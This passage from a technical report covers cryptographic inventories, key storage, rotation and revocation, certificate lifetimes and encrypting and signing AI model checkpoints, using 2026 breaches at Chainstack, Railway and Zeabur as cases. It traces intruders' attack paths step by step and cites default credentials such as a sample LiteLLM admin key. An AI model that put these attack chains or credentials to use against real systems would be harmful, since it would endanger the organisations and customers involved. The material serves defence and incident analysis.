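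The estimate assumes that the scans are independent, meaning that a certificate's chance of turning up in one does not depend on whether it turned up in the other. Real scans often break this assumption because they miss the same things. If the company has another 200 certificates in test systems that neither scan can reach, the counts of 300, 200 and 150 and the estimate of 400 stay the same, but the true total is 600 and the inventory is only 58% complete. Näther and Hirsch's handmade list is an extreme case. Their scanner found everything on it, so the formula would put the number missing at zero, however short the list was.

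The formula can also overestimate. A KMS query and a source-code scan look for largely different assets. If they found 300 and 200 with only 20 in common, the formula would give 3,000, mostly because of the difference between the tools rather than the number of assets the company has. Bad matching also raises the estimate. If the software failed to match 30 of the 150 shared certificates, the estimate would rise from 400 to 500.

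The method therefore works best within one kind of asset, with two tools that could each have found any item of that kind. Since tools tend to miss the same items, the result is better read as a lower limit on how many items exist.

### Blind spots in AI pipelines

A daily snapshot of running systems has about a 3% chance (40 of 1,440 minutes) of catching a 40-minute training job. Recording every job's token would be pointless anyway, because the token has expired by the time anyone reads the record. The inventory should instead hold one record for the rule that decides which jobs get a token and what the token permits. The cloud provider's log of issued tokens can show how often jobs use the rule.

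By contrast, a key that a researcher pastes into a notebook may remain for years on a laptop that no scanner checks. It is easier to find such keys through the service that issued them. For example, Marlow's administrator can list the active tokens on its hosting-platform account and ask each researcher what theirs are for.

Test systems are easy to forget because they are meant to be temporary. The October 2026 theft from Chainstack shows how much a test system can expose. Chainstack runs blockchain servers for other companies and is not an AI company, but the attack went through a tool server for AI agents, and the attacker probably used AI agents too.

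A test copy of Grafana, a program that displays monitoring data, was reachable from the internet at Chainstack and still had its default administrator password. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that the attacker logged in on 26 October and used Grafana's proxy function to reach internal services. One of these was an MCP server that required no login and had full administrator rights over the development cluster. The attacker later obtained machine identities and used them to access parts of production on 29 October.

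On 31 October the attacker read secrets in bulk from Chainstack's cloud secrets manager, connected to the database network with a stolen VPN key and searched the customer database, according to an Albanian news report, *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale*. Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off access the same day. Customers' names, email addresses and password hashes may have leaked. The Block reports that Chainstack is treating the credentials for customers' servers as exposed and has told customers to replace them.

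Chainstack found no sign that the attacker exploited a software flaw. The attack relied on a default password, a missing login, excessive permissions and long-lived credentials. A secret scanner would probably not have found the default password, because it was in Grafana's documentation and might not have appeared in any of Chainstack's files. The attacker also read secrets from the secrets manager, which stored them in one place. An inventory might have helped if it had listed the test server with an owner and an end date, and each machine identity with its callers, which would have shown a path from development into production.

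Default credentials are common in AI systems too. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 294 of the 3,074 LiteLLM gateways Wiz tested on the open internet accepted the sample administrator key, which exposed the model providers' keys inside. The practical way for an organization to find such systems is to try well-known default credentials on its own addresses.

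An internal scan cannot find copies of a key on another company's platform. *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) describes how an attacker got into the hosting company through a flaw in one user's public service and read part of the company's production database, including API keys that customers had stored in their project settings. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that three more companies disclosed break-ins in early November. The `copies-outside` field in Marlow's record is for incidents like these, and only the people who handed over the keys can fill it in.

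### Legal demands for inventories

Several legal sources demand an inventory, and most are vague about what it must contain. The newest is US Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It requires the cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST to publish the minimum elements of a CBOM by 19 March 2027. The elements must allow automated assessment of the cryptography in a piece of hardware or software. The order also told each federal agency to name an official within 30 days to oversee its cryptographic inventory.

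Marin Ivezic, a consultant whose firm carries out cryptographic inventories, points out in *Guarding the CBOM* (2026) that the order does not require anyone to produce a CBOM. Agencies already had to submit inventories under an earlier memorandum, which Liu cites. Ivezic also describes rules for payment companies and for India. The official European recommendation that Hess quotes in *Advancing Cryptographic Transparency* is addressed to governments and has less force.

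| Source of the demand | Who it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum M-23-02 | US federal agencies | An inventory of cryptographic systems by May 2023 and every year after |
| Executive Order 14412 | CISA and NIST | Minimum elements of a CBOM by 19 March 2027 |
| Payment card standard PCI DSS, requirement 12.3.3 | Organisations within the standard's scope | A documented inventory of cipher suites and protocols, since 31 March 2025 |
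| CERT-In guidelines, July 2025 | Organisations in India | One inventory of cryptographic assets with restricted access |
| European recommendation | Member States | Support for inventories, preferably in a standard format such as CBOM |

None of these would clearly cover an API key in a notebook. The card standard covers cipher suites and protocols, and the US rules are mainly about quantum computers. Buyers may ask for more than regulators do, since Molchanovsky and colleagues advise companies to request a CBOM from suppliers before buying.

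### An inventory as a map for attackers

A good inventory shows which systems are weak, which face the internet and which will take longest to fix. Ivezic argues that this makes it a ranked list of targets. He cites an experiment by Deng, Yang and Rushanan, who took the SBOM of a real cardiac device, chose nine serious known flaws in its components and asked OpenAI's o3 model to write an exploit for each. Seven worked, at less than 20 cents of computing each. The experiment is limited evidence for his argument because the researchers attacked copies of the components in containers rather than the device itself, picked the nine flaws from a longer list, and used an SBOM rather than a CBOM. Still, a CBOM would save an attacker some of the work, because it lists weak algorithms directly.

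Ivezic also argues that a CBOM stays dangerous for longer than a penetration test report, which loses most of its value once the team has fixed the findings. The CBOM entries an attacker wants most are systems that are hard to replace, so they stay in the list for years.

His reply to the objection is that a company is no safer without an inventory, because an attacker can scan its public systems anyway, while the company itself doesn't know what they contain. This is convincing for public systems but less so for internal ones, where an outsider could learn something new from the inventory. However, an intruder who can read an internal inventory has usually already got far into the company's systems. Chainstack's attacker went from a test server to the customer database in five days, and none of the three reports mentions a stolen inventory. A properly built inventory also contains no keys,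 whereas an attacker can use the contents of a secrets manager immediately.

On balance, it is therefore better to keep an inventory and restrict who can read it. Ivezic recommends giving it the organisation's strictest classification, showing most readers only summary figures, and raising an alert whenever someone runs a query such as "every internet-facing system with RSA-2048". CycloneDX 1.7 helps little with this because its only handling field is the optional sharing label set to `AMBER` in Marlow's record. The label defaults to `CLEAR`, which permits unrestricted sharing.

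Ivezic worries most about an attacker who changes the inventory instead of stealing it. Someone who marks a vulnerable server as fixed can keep it vulnerable for years, because the company's staff will skip it. The defences are a change log that nobody can silently edit, having different people scan and mark work as done, and regularly comparing the inventory with the raw scan results.

He hasn't decided whether to store the most revealing combinations of fields together. Keeping the fields in separate databases helps only if no single account can read them all. Marlow can apply the same principle more easily to its build pipeline. The pipeline has to submit a CBOM for each release but never needs to read the rest of the inventory, so its credential should not allow it to.

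## Storing, rotating and revoking keys

An inventory can hold the steps for replacing Marlow's model signing key, but they work only if Marlow stored the key well, knows every program that uses it and can revoke it.

### The life of a key

Every key passes through generation, storage, use, rotation, revocation and destruction. What happens at each stage depends on the kind of key. For example, Marlow handles the master key that protects its stored claim files differently from the API key that an insurer gave it.

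The KMS generates the master key itself, so no copy exists anywhere else. If an engineer made the key on a laptop and uploaded it, the laptop and its backups would keep copies. The insurer generates the API key, and someone at Marlow has to copy it from a web page into a vault, so the key passes through a browser, a clipboard and perhaps a chat message on the way.

When a program needs the master key, it sends data to the KMS, which checks the program's permission, encrypts or decrypts the data, and logs the call. But the collector has to send the whole API key with every request, so every machine that runs it holds a readable copy.

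Rotating a master key usually means that the KMS creates a new version for new data and keeps the old version to decrypt old data. This limits how much data depends on one version. But if a thief already has the data key for a claim file, encrypting that data key under a new master key does not stop the thief from reading the file. Marlow would have to encrypt the file again with a new data key, and the thief could still read any earlier copy.

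| Kind of key | The old key after rotation | What revocation breaks | When to destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key for encryption | Stays available to decrypt old data | Every attempt to read that data | When nobody needs the data |
| Signing key | Signs nothing more, but the public key still verifies old signatures | Trust in everything the key signed | As soon as its term ends |
| API key | Has no further use | Every program that still sends it | At once, by deleting it at the provider |

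Destroying a master key makes every file that depends on it unreadable, including backups. Cloud services therefore usually wait some days before carrying out a request to delete a key. Some companies destroy keys on purpose to make data unreadable, since destroying one key is easier than finding and erasing every copy of a large data set.

### Envelope encryption

Railway, one of the hosting companies that intruders broke into in autumn 2026, has explained in detail how it adopted envelope encryption for its customers' environment variables.

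At first Railway sent every variable to Google's KMS separately. Each request took about 20 milliseconds, and some deployments had hundreds of variables, so the slowest took around ten seconds to decrypt. Google also limits the number of requests, and above the limit every operation fails for a while. Railway's *Upgrading 3 Million Variables to Envelope Encryption*, an undated post that is older than the 2026 theft, describes the replacement. To store a variable:

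1. The program generates a random 256-bit data key, K.
2. It encrypts the variable with K, which gives the ciphertext C = Enc(K, variable).
3. It sends K to the KMS, which encrypts it with the master key M and returns W = Enc(M, K).
4. It stores W and C side by side.

To read the variable, the program sends W to the KMS. If the program has permission, the KMS returns K = Dec(M, W), and the program computes Dec(K, C) on its own machine. Railway creates one data key for each environment (a separate copy of a project, such as testing or production), so a deployment with 300 variables needs only one call to the KMS, and calls fell tenfold. Because each ciphertext carries its own encrypted data key, variables encrypted under old and new keys can coexist, and Railway converted more than 3 million variables without stopping the service.

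If each environment has its own data key, a key that leaks from a program's memory exposes only that environment. Railway also argues that separate data keys limit the damage of a brute-force attack, but nobody can try all the values of a 256-bit key, so separate keys add no practical protection against such an attack.

What envelope encryption protects against depends mostly on who may call the KMS.

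| Arrangement | A thief copies the database | A thief steals a credential that may call the KMS | An intruder controls the running program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key file on the same server | Safe only if the thief misses the key file | Does not apply | Takes the key and can decrypt every copy from then on |
| KMS called for every value | Unreadable | Can decrypt everything, with one logged call per value | Can decrypt what the program may, while access lasts |
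| Envelope encryption with one master key | Unreadable | Can decrypt everything, with one logged call per data key | Can also take the data keys in memory |
| Envelope encryption with a master key and separate permission for each customer | Unreadable | Can decrypt one customer's data | Depends on how many customers the program serves |

An HSM changes none of these entries, because it will decrypt for anyone who presents a valid credential. It does protect the master key from somebody who controls the KMS's servers and could otherwise copy the key out of memory. This matters after a break-in, because a thief who could only call the KMS loses access when the company revokes the credential, but a thief with a copy of the master key does not.

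The request limit that caused problems for Railway can also slow a thief. Once Railway needed fewer calls, it cut its own quota by several orders of magnitude. At ten calls a second, decrypting 100,000 data keys would take nearly three hours, which leaves time for an alert.

Some hosting platforms offer write-only storage. Railway lets customers "seal" a variable so that builds and deployments still receive its value but neither the dashboard nor the API will show it. Sealing protects against a stolen dashboard session, but not against an intruder inside the platform. Vercel, another hosting company, had a similar option, but customers had to choose it, and in the breach that Trend Micro (2026) analysed, the attacker could read environment variables that nobody had marked as "sensitive".

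### Railway, October 2026

Railway's customers had encrypted variables, and an intruder still read a large number of them. Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) gives most of the sequence.

At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the intruder used an unknown flaw to partly escape the isolated environment where Railway builds customers' software. Builds for several customers shared one virtual machine, and the flaw exposed some of that machine's files. One of those files contained the credential that build servers use to upload finished images and reach a few other internal systems.

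The intruder tried this credential unsuccessfully in various places before Temporal, the system Railway uses to schedule build steps, accepted it as a trusted client. According to iTnews, this exposed the stored histories of 353 builds, some of which contained customers' variables. One recent build was for Railway's own support site, whose code shares a repository with many of the company's services. The build credential could also fetch snapshots of a build's code, so the intruder obtained a copy of Railway's source code.

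An engineer received an alert about unusual calls to the image store at 13:58, six and a half hours after the theft. At 17:28 the team revoked the build credential and restricted what build servers could reach, then resumed builds without knowing that the intruder had the source code.

In that code the intruder found a misconfigured identity binding, a rule that decides which program may act under which cloud identity. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges* explains that the intruder used the mistake to get temporary cloud credentials, which gave access to the production database and the means to decrypt its contents. Railway shut the intruder out at 09:24 on 21 October, almost 26 hours after the first theft.

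| Step | What the intruder gained | Which condition of hygiene failed |
|---|---|---|
| Build machine to build credential | Access to some internal systems | Protected storage: the credential sat in a file on a machine that ran customers' code |
| Build credential to Temporal | Histories of 353 builds | One purpose: Temporal accepted a credential meant for finishing builds |
| Build histories to secrets | Some customers' variables | Protected storage: task records kept copies of secrets |
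| Build credential to source code | A guide to the whole platform | One purpose: the same credential opened customers' builds and Railway's own code |
| Identity binding to cloud credentials | A privileged identity | One purpose: the binding let the wrong program use that identity |
| Internal machine to customers' variables | The power to decrypt for many customers | Protected storage and one purpose: one credential on a reachable machine could decrypt in bulk |

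None of the accounts suggests that the intruder broke any encryption. Encryption helped a little, since a copy of the database alone would have been useless and the intruder had to reach another machine. Revocation disabled the old build credential, but only ten hours after the theft, when the source code had already been taken. Hygiene could not have prevented the first step of the attack, which relied on an unknown flaw. It could have prevented the second, because a credential for finishing builds should not have had access to Temporal's records of other builds.

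Railway says the intruder may have decrypted variables in at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) reports that the company's investigators could not identify which values the intruder had recovered. The intruder also took tokens for linked accounts, such as GitHub, from 1,852 users. Unauthorised AI use on the stolen keys cost about $740,000.

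Database logs show that the intruder selected variables by name. The envelope encryption Railway described covers only the value, so a thief can use a name such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` to choose which entries to decrypt first. Meaningless names would slow a thief down a little but also make the owner's inventory harder to keep.

*Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), published at 20:44 UTC on 21 October, told all users to replace every stored key immediately. It also announced that all deployments were paused, so customers could not put new keys into their running programs. They had to either revoke a key at once and break their own service, or wait and leave a possibly stolen key working. Rotation guides don't usually cover this choice. Railway restored builds for all plans 26 hours later. It had asked the AI providers to revoke keys themselves, which was probably the quickest protection, even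 though it could interrupt customers without warning.

Who pays for the stolen use depends on the provider. When Railway published its report, Amazon and Google had begun refunds, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were reviewing claims one by one, OpenRouter was holding to its no-refund terms, and talks with Anthropic were continuing. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers do not.

### Zeabur, August 2026

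The theft at Zeabur was similar, but the keys were weaker. Lin traces it across four boundaries, starting with a known type of flaw, missing authorisation checks, in a chat application that a customer had deployed on a shared cluster. From there the attacker could connect over the cluster's internal network to a cache of routing information, which also held old Zeabur API keys with no scope and no expiry date. The attacker tested these keys in bulk and found one that belonged to a team administrator.

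With the administrator's key, the attacker read the settings of an internal management service. These included a long-lived key for the root user of Zeabur's AWS account, which can do anything in the account. The last barrier was around the production database, which runs at a different cloud provider and has no public entry point. A scheduled clean-up job on the shared cluster reached the database over a private connection, using a credential that could read far more than the job required. The attacker used this access to read the names and values of customers' variables. Lin mentions no separate step to decrypt them.

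The old API keys failed the purpose and limited-lifetime conditions, and the root key failed both of those and the storage condition. Zeabur had already decided to retire the old keys and the shared clusters. It announced the end of shared clusters in February and stopped accepting new projects on them in March, but existing services and the old keys kept working, and the plan could not improve security until the last of those keys stopped working.

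The two cases also differed in timing. One AWS key was used to authenticate to Amazon 47 seconds after the attacker read it, and the root key was used within three and a half minutes. Railway's own alert detected its intruder on the first day. Zeabur learned of the theft from a report of API key abuse 24 hours after the first unusual request. Its first notice to customers understated the scope, and a second notice followed eight hours later.

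Zeabur now stores the variables of new services on a customer's own dedicated server by default, so someone who gains access to the central database will not find them there. The change does not cover shared clusters, and Lin points out that it does not invalidate any credential the attacker already has.

### Replacing a key without an outage

Railway's *Rotate API Keys and Database Credentials Without Downtime* builds its advice on one rule, that no running program should ever hold a credential that someone has already revoked. The owner therefore needs a period in which the old key and the new one both work. The whole procedure has seven steps:

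1. Find every user of the key. Compare the inventory record with the provider's log of calls, and look back far enough to include the rarest job. A week of logs will not show a monthly report.
2. Issue a new key with the same permissions or fewer, and test it before changing any program.
3. Leave the old key working.
4. Move the users over. Most programs read their settings only when they start, so each one needs a restart. If its health check uses the new key, a bad key fails the check and the old version keeps running.
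5. Watch for calls that still use the old key. After the last known user has moved, any such call comes from a forgotten program or a thief.
6. Disable the old key, wait, and then delete it. An administrator can switch a disabled key back on if something breaks.
7. Send requests with the old key until it has clearly stopped working everywhere.

Step 4 is easier if several programs refer to one stored copy of the key, because one edit changes the key for all of them. But a shared copy also tempts teams to use one key for programs that should have separate ones.

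Some providers cancel the old key when they issue a new one. For these, Railway suggests that a program hold two keys and try the second if the provider refuses the first, but this helps only if two keys can be valid at once. Railway's published sequence puts the current key in the second slot before requesting a replacement. The provider then cancels that key, so both slots hold a cancelled key until the next deployment. With such a provider, Marlow would have to open a second account with its own key or change the key while the program is idle, which for the nightly collector could be any afternoon.

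An administrator can rotate a database password with a proper overlap by creating a second database user with the same permissions, moving the programs to it and then removing the first user. The cruder method is to change the existing user's password. Open connections survive the change, which keeps Marlow's programs running but also leaves an intruder connected. After a theft, the administrator has to close those connections too.

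A known theft may reverse the order. If the owner revokes first, programs fail until they receive the new key, and if the owner moves programs first, the thief keeps access for the same length of time. So the comparison is

revoke first if: thief's damage per hour > cost of an outage per hour

If an hour without outside models costs Marlow $2,000, it should revoke a stolen key first whenever a thief might spend more than $2,000 an hour with it. The Jet Night supplier's victim was losing roughly $125,000 an hour. If the stolen key opens claim files, putting an hourly price on the theft makes little sense, and Marlow should accept the outage.

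### Where replacement goes wrong

The most common failure is probably an incomplete list in step 1. Grafana Labs, the company behind the monitoring program, replaced its credentials after a poisoned software package hit it on 11 May 2026, but it missed one. The company explained that the data available at the time made the list look complete.

Keys get copied to places that their owners rarely check. menow.fr, a French technology site, summarises Railway's advice to customers with AWS keys and warns that the same key pair may also be in use on a developer's computer or in a build pipeline. Replacing the pair in one place can break the others, or leave the old pair active so that they keep working. Customers also send keys to support staff. After its support records were stolen from Salesforce, Cloudflare searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all.

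Short-lived tokens can remain valid after the owner deletes the long-lived key used to obtain them. Google Cloud warns that this happens with access tokens for service accounts, the identities that programs use. These tokens last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed longer lifetimes, and nobody can revoke them individually. A thief who obtains a token just before the owner deletes the key can therefore keep access for almost the token's full lifetime.

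The owner can block such tokens by disabling the service account, but this also stops every legitimate program that uses it. A narrower option is a deny policy, which blocks the account's access to sensitive functions during the investigation. Google Cloud advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling a disabled account, since an unexpired token would start to work again.

Even a plain API key may keep working after it is deleted. Researchers at Aikido deleted Google API keys and found that some of Google's servers refused them within seconds while others accepted them for up to 23 minutes. SC Media reports an average delay of 16 minutes, compared with about four seconds in a similar test at AWS. The owner cannot speed up the process or see when it has finished. Google also told users in a dialog box that the key could no longer make requests, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted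 Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

A single refused request is therefore poor evidence in step 7. Suppose that a share f of the servers still accept the key and that each request reaches a server at random. The chance that n test requests all fail is

(1 − f)^n

If 5% of servers still accept a revoked key, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that twenty test requests will all be rejected and the owner will wrongly conclude that the key no longer works. A thief who sends thousands of requests will still get through. Repeating the test for half an hour is more reliable than sending a quick burst.

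Revoking a stolen key does not remove whatever the thief created while using it. Zeabur's attacker made a new access key for the company's AI service less than four minutes after the first unusual request, and that key would have kept working after the administrator's key was revoked. Owners have to search the logs for new keys, accounts and permissions, and treat each one as compromised.

### What a rotation schedule can do

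The usual case for scheduled rotation assumes a slow thief. Google Cloud's *Secure service account keys* reasons that attackers may need days or weeks to discover a leaked key, so frequent replacement raises the chance that the key is already invalid when they do. Simple arithmetic shows when that holds. If an owner replaces a key every T days and it leaks at a random point in that period, the chance that it is dead by the time a thief first tries it, d days later, is

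P = d / T (and 100% if d is larger than T)

| Key lifetime | First try after 17 minutes | First try after 7 days | First try after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.003% | 2% | 8% |
| 90 days | 0.01% | 8% | 33% |
| 1 day | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 100% | 100% |

Entro posted keys as bait, and somebody tried them after 17 minutes on average. Rotating keys every 90 days does not stop a thief this fast, because a stolen key keeps working for another 45 days on average. Even a one-hour credential would usually still be valid when the thief tried it, though it would expire soon afterwards.

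Replacing keys on a schedule protects against theft of old copies. Thieves search code history, forgotten backups and former employees' laptops, but a key that has already been replaced is useless to them. Regular replacement also gives staff practice and reveals which keys have no owner before an emergency. It doesn't help against an intruder who is still inside the system that stores the keys, because the new key will be stored there too.

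How long leaked keys stay valid is less certain than most advice implies. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) describes work by GitGuardian and the security firm Synacktiv on keys for the Laravel web framework. Each site uses its key to encrypt cookies and password-reset tokens, and a thief may be able to use it to run code on the server. GitGuardian's records of GitHub contained 10,000 such keys, of which 1,300 came with a web address to test them against. Of those, 400 (31%) were still in use. The 31% is the share in use at one moment, and it covers only keys that came with an address, whose owners may have been more careless than most.

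Demir and colleagues found that working keys had been on public websites for a year on average, but the typical leaked key probably disappears sooner. A search on a single day is far more likely to catch a key that stays online for three years than one that stays for three days. A key removed from a website may also still work. A proper estimate of how long leaked keys keep working would require researchers to collect keys on the day they leak and test the same ones every week. Still, the snapshots all show that many owners never react, and Google is worried enough that it sent its cloud customers a mandatory notice in March naming long-lived credentials as a leading cause of unauthorised access (PPC Land, 2026).

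### Limits on a stolen key

Since rotation is too slow for a quick thief, the owner has to limit in advance what the key can do.

| Control | Effect on a thief | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Ends the spending at a known amount | Does not protect data; the thief can use up the budget and stop the owner's service |
| Narrow permissions | Blocks other models, files and functions | The key still does its permitted job for the thief |
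| Address limits | Blocks calls from anywhere else | Useless against an intruder on the owner's server, and weak where customers share addresses |
| Expiry within the hour | Makes each stolen copy worthless quickly | Useless if the thief can keep requesting new ones |

For model providers' keys, the spending cap is the most valuable of these, because the thief is after money. Under30CEO's *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill* recommends hard monthly caps and a separate key for each application and environment, but gives no evidence of how much either saves. The two work better together. With one key for everything, a thief who exhausts the cap also stops Marlow's live assistant. If the test system has its own key and a small cap, losing that key costs little. A daily cap is better than a monthly one, since a thief can spend a month's budget in an afternoon.

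Address limits work well for Marlow's gateway, which calls providers from a few fixed servers. They work less well for customers of a hosting platform, because programs from many customers may send traffic from the same addresses, and a rule that allows those addresses allows all of those customers. For the same reason, an unfamiliar address in a log may be a sign of an intrusion but doesn't prove one, according to Railway's guide for its Google Cloud customers.

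Hourly credentials are the strongest protection when a copy leaks into a log or a repository. But the Railway intruder was able to use temporary cloud credentials because the badly configured binding issued them. With hourly credentials, the main thing to protect is the rule that issues them. Marlow would still need the other controls for providers that offer only long-lived keys.

### Public web certificates

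Public web certificates are the one area where an outside body is forcing everyone to use shorter lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum validity of a public TLS certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029 (Helme; SSLInsights, *CA/Browser Forum’s 47-Day Certificate Roadmap*, last reviewed July 2026).

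Shorter certificate lifetimes help because browsers and other programs often do not check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Without that check, a thief with the private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. If the theft happens at a random moment in the certificate's life, the thief has 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 under the new one. This benefit depends on generating a new key pair at each renewal, because a new certificate for the stolen key gives the thief another 47 days.

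The work grows in proportion. A careful operator renews well before the expiry date, and AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* assumes renewal after about two thirds of the lifetime. For 10,000 certificates, the number of renewals a year is 10,000 × 365 divided by the interval in days:

| Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year at the last moment | Interval at two thirds | Renewals a year at two thirds |
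|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days (until March 2026) | 9,171 | 265 days | 13,774 |
| 200 days (now) | 18,250 | 133 days | 27,444 |
| 100 days (March 2027) | 36,500 | 66 days | 55,303 |
| 47 days (March 2029) | 77,660 | 30 days | 121,667 |

At ten minutes each, 13,774 manual renewals take about 2,300 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job. The number needed in 2029 would take more than 20,000 hours, the work of eleven or twelve full-time employees. The time to notice and repair a failed renewal also shrinks, from 133 days for an operator who renews after 265 days to 17 days for one who renews after 30. If one renewal in a thousand fails, the company will have about 120 failures a year to catch, each within 17 days.

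Software has to renew certificates automatically, usually through a protocol called ACME. A program on Marlow's server asks the authority for a certificate and receives a random value. The program publishes that value on the website or in the domain's DNS records, the public directory that links names to addresses. If the authority finds the value there, it signs a certificate for the public key that the program sends. The server then has to load the new certificate. Scripts sometimes omit this step, so a monitor should connect from outside and check the expiry date on the certificate that visitors receive.

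The ballot also shortens how long an authority may reuse a customer's proof of domain control, from 398 days to 10. By 2029 almost every renewal will need a new proof. If the proof goes into DNS, the renewal program needs a credential that can edit DNS records, and anyone who stole it could obtain valid certificates for Marlow's domain without access to its servers. Marlow should restrict the credential to the one type of record that the proof uses, and list it in the inventory as a separate key.

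## Keys that encrypt, sign and attest to AI models

Revoking a key cannot recover a stolen model, so the keys for a model file have to protect it before a theft. Marlow uses a data key to encrypt the file, another key to sign it, and keys inside processors to help the KMS determine whether a server may decrypt the model. Marlow did not create the keys inside the processors and cannot replace them.

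### Encrypting a checkpoint

The usual way to encrypt a large file is AES-GCM, which hides the data and also detects any change to it. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, set out the method for NIST. Each encryption takes a key, a message and a nonce, normally a 96-bit value that must never repeat under the same key. AES turns the nonce and a 32-bit counter into a stream of 16-byte blocks. The program then combines the stream with the message by XOR, a bitwise operation that undoes itself when repeated:

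ciphertext block i = message block i XOR AES(key, nonce ‖ i + 1)

It also computes a tag, usually 128 bits long, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the data.

The counter limits a message to 2^32 − 2 blocks (2^39 − 256 bits, or just under 64 GiB), because two of its 2^32 values are unavailable for data. Some software did not enforce this limit, and the patch *cipher* adds the check to one cryptographic library.

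A separate limit applies to the number of messages per key. If programs pick nonces at random, the chance that two of n nonces match is about n²/2^97. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) gives the cap as 2^32 messages, at which the chance of a match is about one in 8.6 billion.

The caution is needed because reusing a nonce with the same key produces the same stream. Suppose Marlow used one key for every checkpoint and numbered the chunks of each checkpoint from zero, with the chunk number as the nonce. The first checkpoint of a fine-tuning run may be identical to the openly available model the run started from. If the files had the same layout, a thief could download that model, XOR it with the first encrypted checkpoint to recover the stream, and decrypt every later checkpoint without the key. NIST adds that a repeated nonce can expose the subkey used to compute the tags, which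 a thief could use to alter files undetected.

Consider a checkpoint of 2 terabytes (2 × 10^12 bytes). It needs at least 30 messages, but messages of 64 GiB are impractical. A program should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so it would have to hold 64 GiB in memory first. With chunks of 1 MiB, the checkpoint takes 1,907,349 messages, and one key with random nonces covers

2^32 / 1,907,349 ≈ 2,250 checkpoints

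A job that saves a checkpoint every hour would reach the limit after 94 days.

The total amount of data encrypted under one key also matters, because as it grows, an attacker becomes better at telling which of two known messages a ciphertext contains. AWS puts this advantage at 50% after 2^68 bytes and keeps it below 2^-32 by default. Since the advantage grows with the square of the data, it reaches 2^-32 at about 2^52.5 bytes, or 3,180 of these checkpoints.

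| Chunk size | Messages per checkpoint | Checkpoints before 2^32 messages | Checkpoints before AWS's data margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GiB | 30 | 143 million | 3,180 |
| 16 MiB | 119,210 | 36,000 | 3,180 |
| 1 MiB | 1,907,349 | 2,250 | 3,180 |

The data margin is very cautious for model weights, because a thief would gain little by guessing which of two known files Marlow encrypted. The message limit is harder to respect than it looks, because hundreds of machines may write parts of a checkpoint at the same time, and somebody has to count messages across all of them and every job that shares the key.

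Giving each checkpoint a fresh data key, encrypted under the master key (envelope encryption), removes the need to track the total number of messages across checkpoints. Each key then encrypts 1.9 million messages, 0.04% of its limit, and the chance of a repeated random nonce is about 1 in 4 × 10^16. The program can instead use the chunk number as the nonce, as long as it starts again with a new key if a write fails halfway and the contents change. A leaked data key exposes only one checkpoint. This scheme adds one KMS call per checkpoint. Nonces and tags add 28 bytes to each chunk, or 53 megabytes per checkpoint.

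A chunk's GCM tag shows that the chunk is intact but not that it is in the right place, so an attacker with write access could swap two chunks undetected. To prevent this, the program should use GCM's ability to authenticate extra data without encrypting it to tie each chunk to its checkpoint, its position and the total number of chunks.

NIST is revising the 2007 text but has not yet drafted a replacement. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which closed on 31 July, confirms that the revision will drop tags shorter than 96 bits. It also proposes a wider version, wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and up to 2^64 messages per key. At that limit, Marlow would never need to count messages. In 2025 NIST also considered approving methods that derive a new key along with each nonce, which would build the fresh-key approach into the algorithm. The old limits apply until NIST finishes the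 revision.

### Signing a model

Encryption hides a model but does not identify who made it, since anyone with permission to use the master key can encrypt a different file. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released an open-source tool that signs models of any format or size. They work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and the project belongs to OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, which later turned the signature format into a specification. Signing and checking take four steps:

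1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. This includes the settings and the tokenizer, the file that splits text into the units the model reads, as well as the weights.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature and manifest together in one small file.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It should refuse the model if a file has changed, is missing or does not appear in the list.

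The fourth step takes time. At 2 gigabytes a second, one processor core needs about 17 minutes to hash a 2-terabyte model, so operators have a reason to skip the check when servers restart. Hashing many files in parallel shortens the wait. A server also has to load the same bytes it checked, because an intruder could otherwise replace a file between the check and the load.

Checking who signed a model is as important as checking that the signature is valid. Anyone can create a key pair and produce a valid signature, so a program that accepts any valid signature provides no protection. The OpenSSF tool accepts ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates and Sigstore, a public signing service that uses logins instead of long-lived keys.

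With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an account provider and the tool generates a single-use key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The tool signs the manifest, records the event in a public log and discards the private key. The verifier later uses the log to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the verifier has to specify both the expected account and login provider.

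| | Long-lived signing key | One-time key tied to a login |
|---|---|---|
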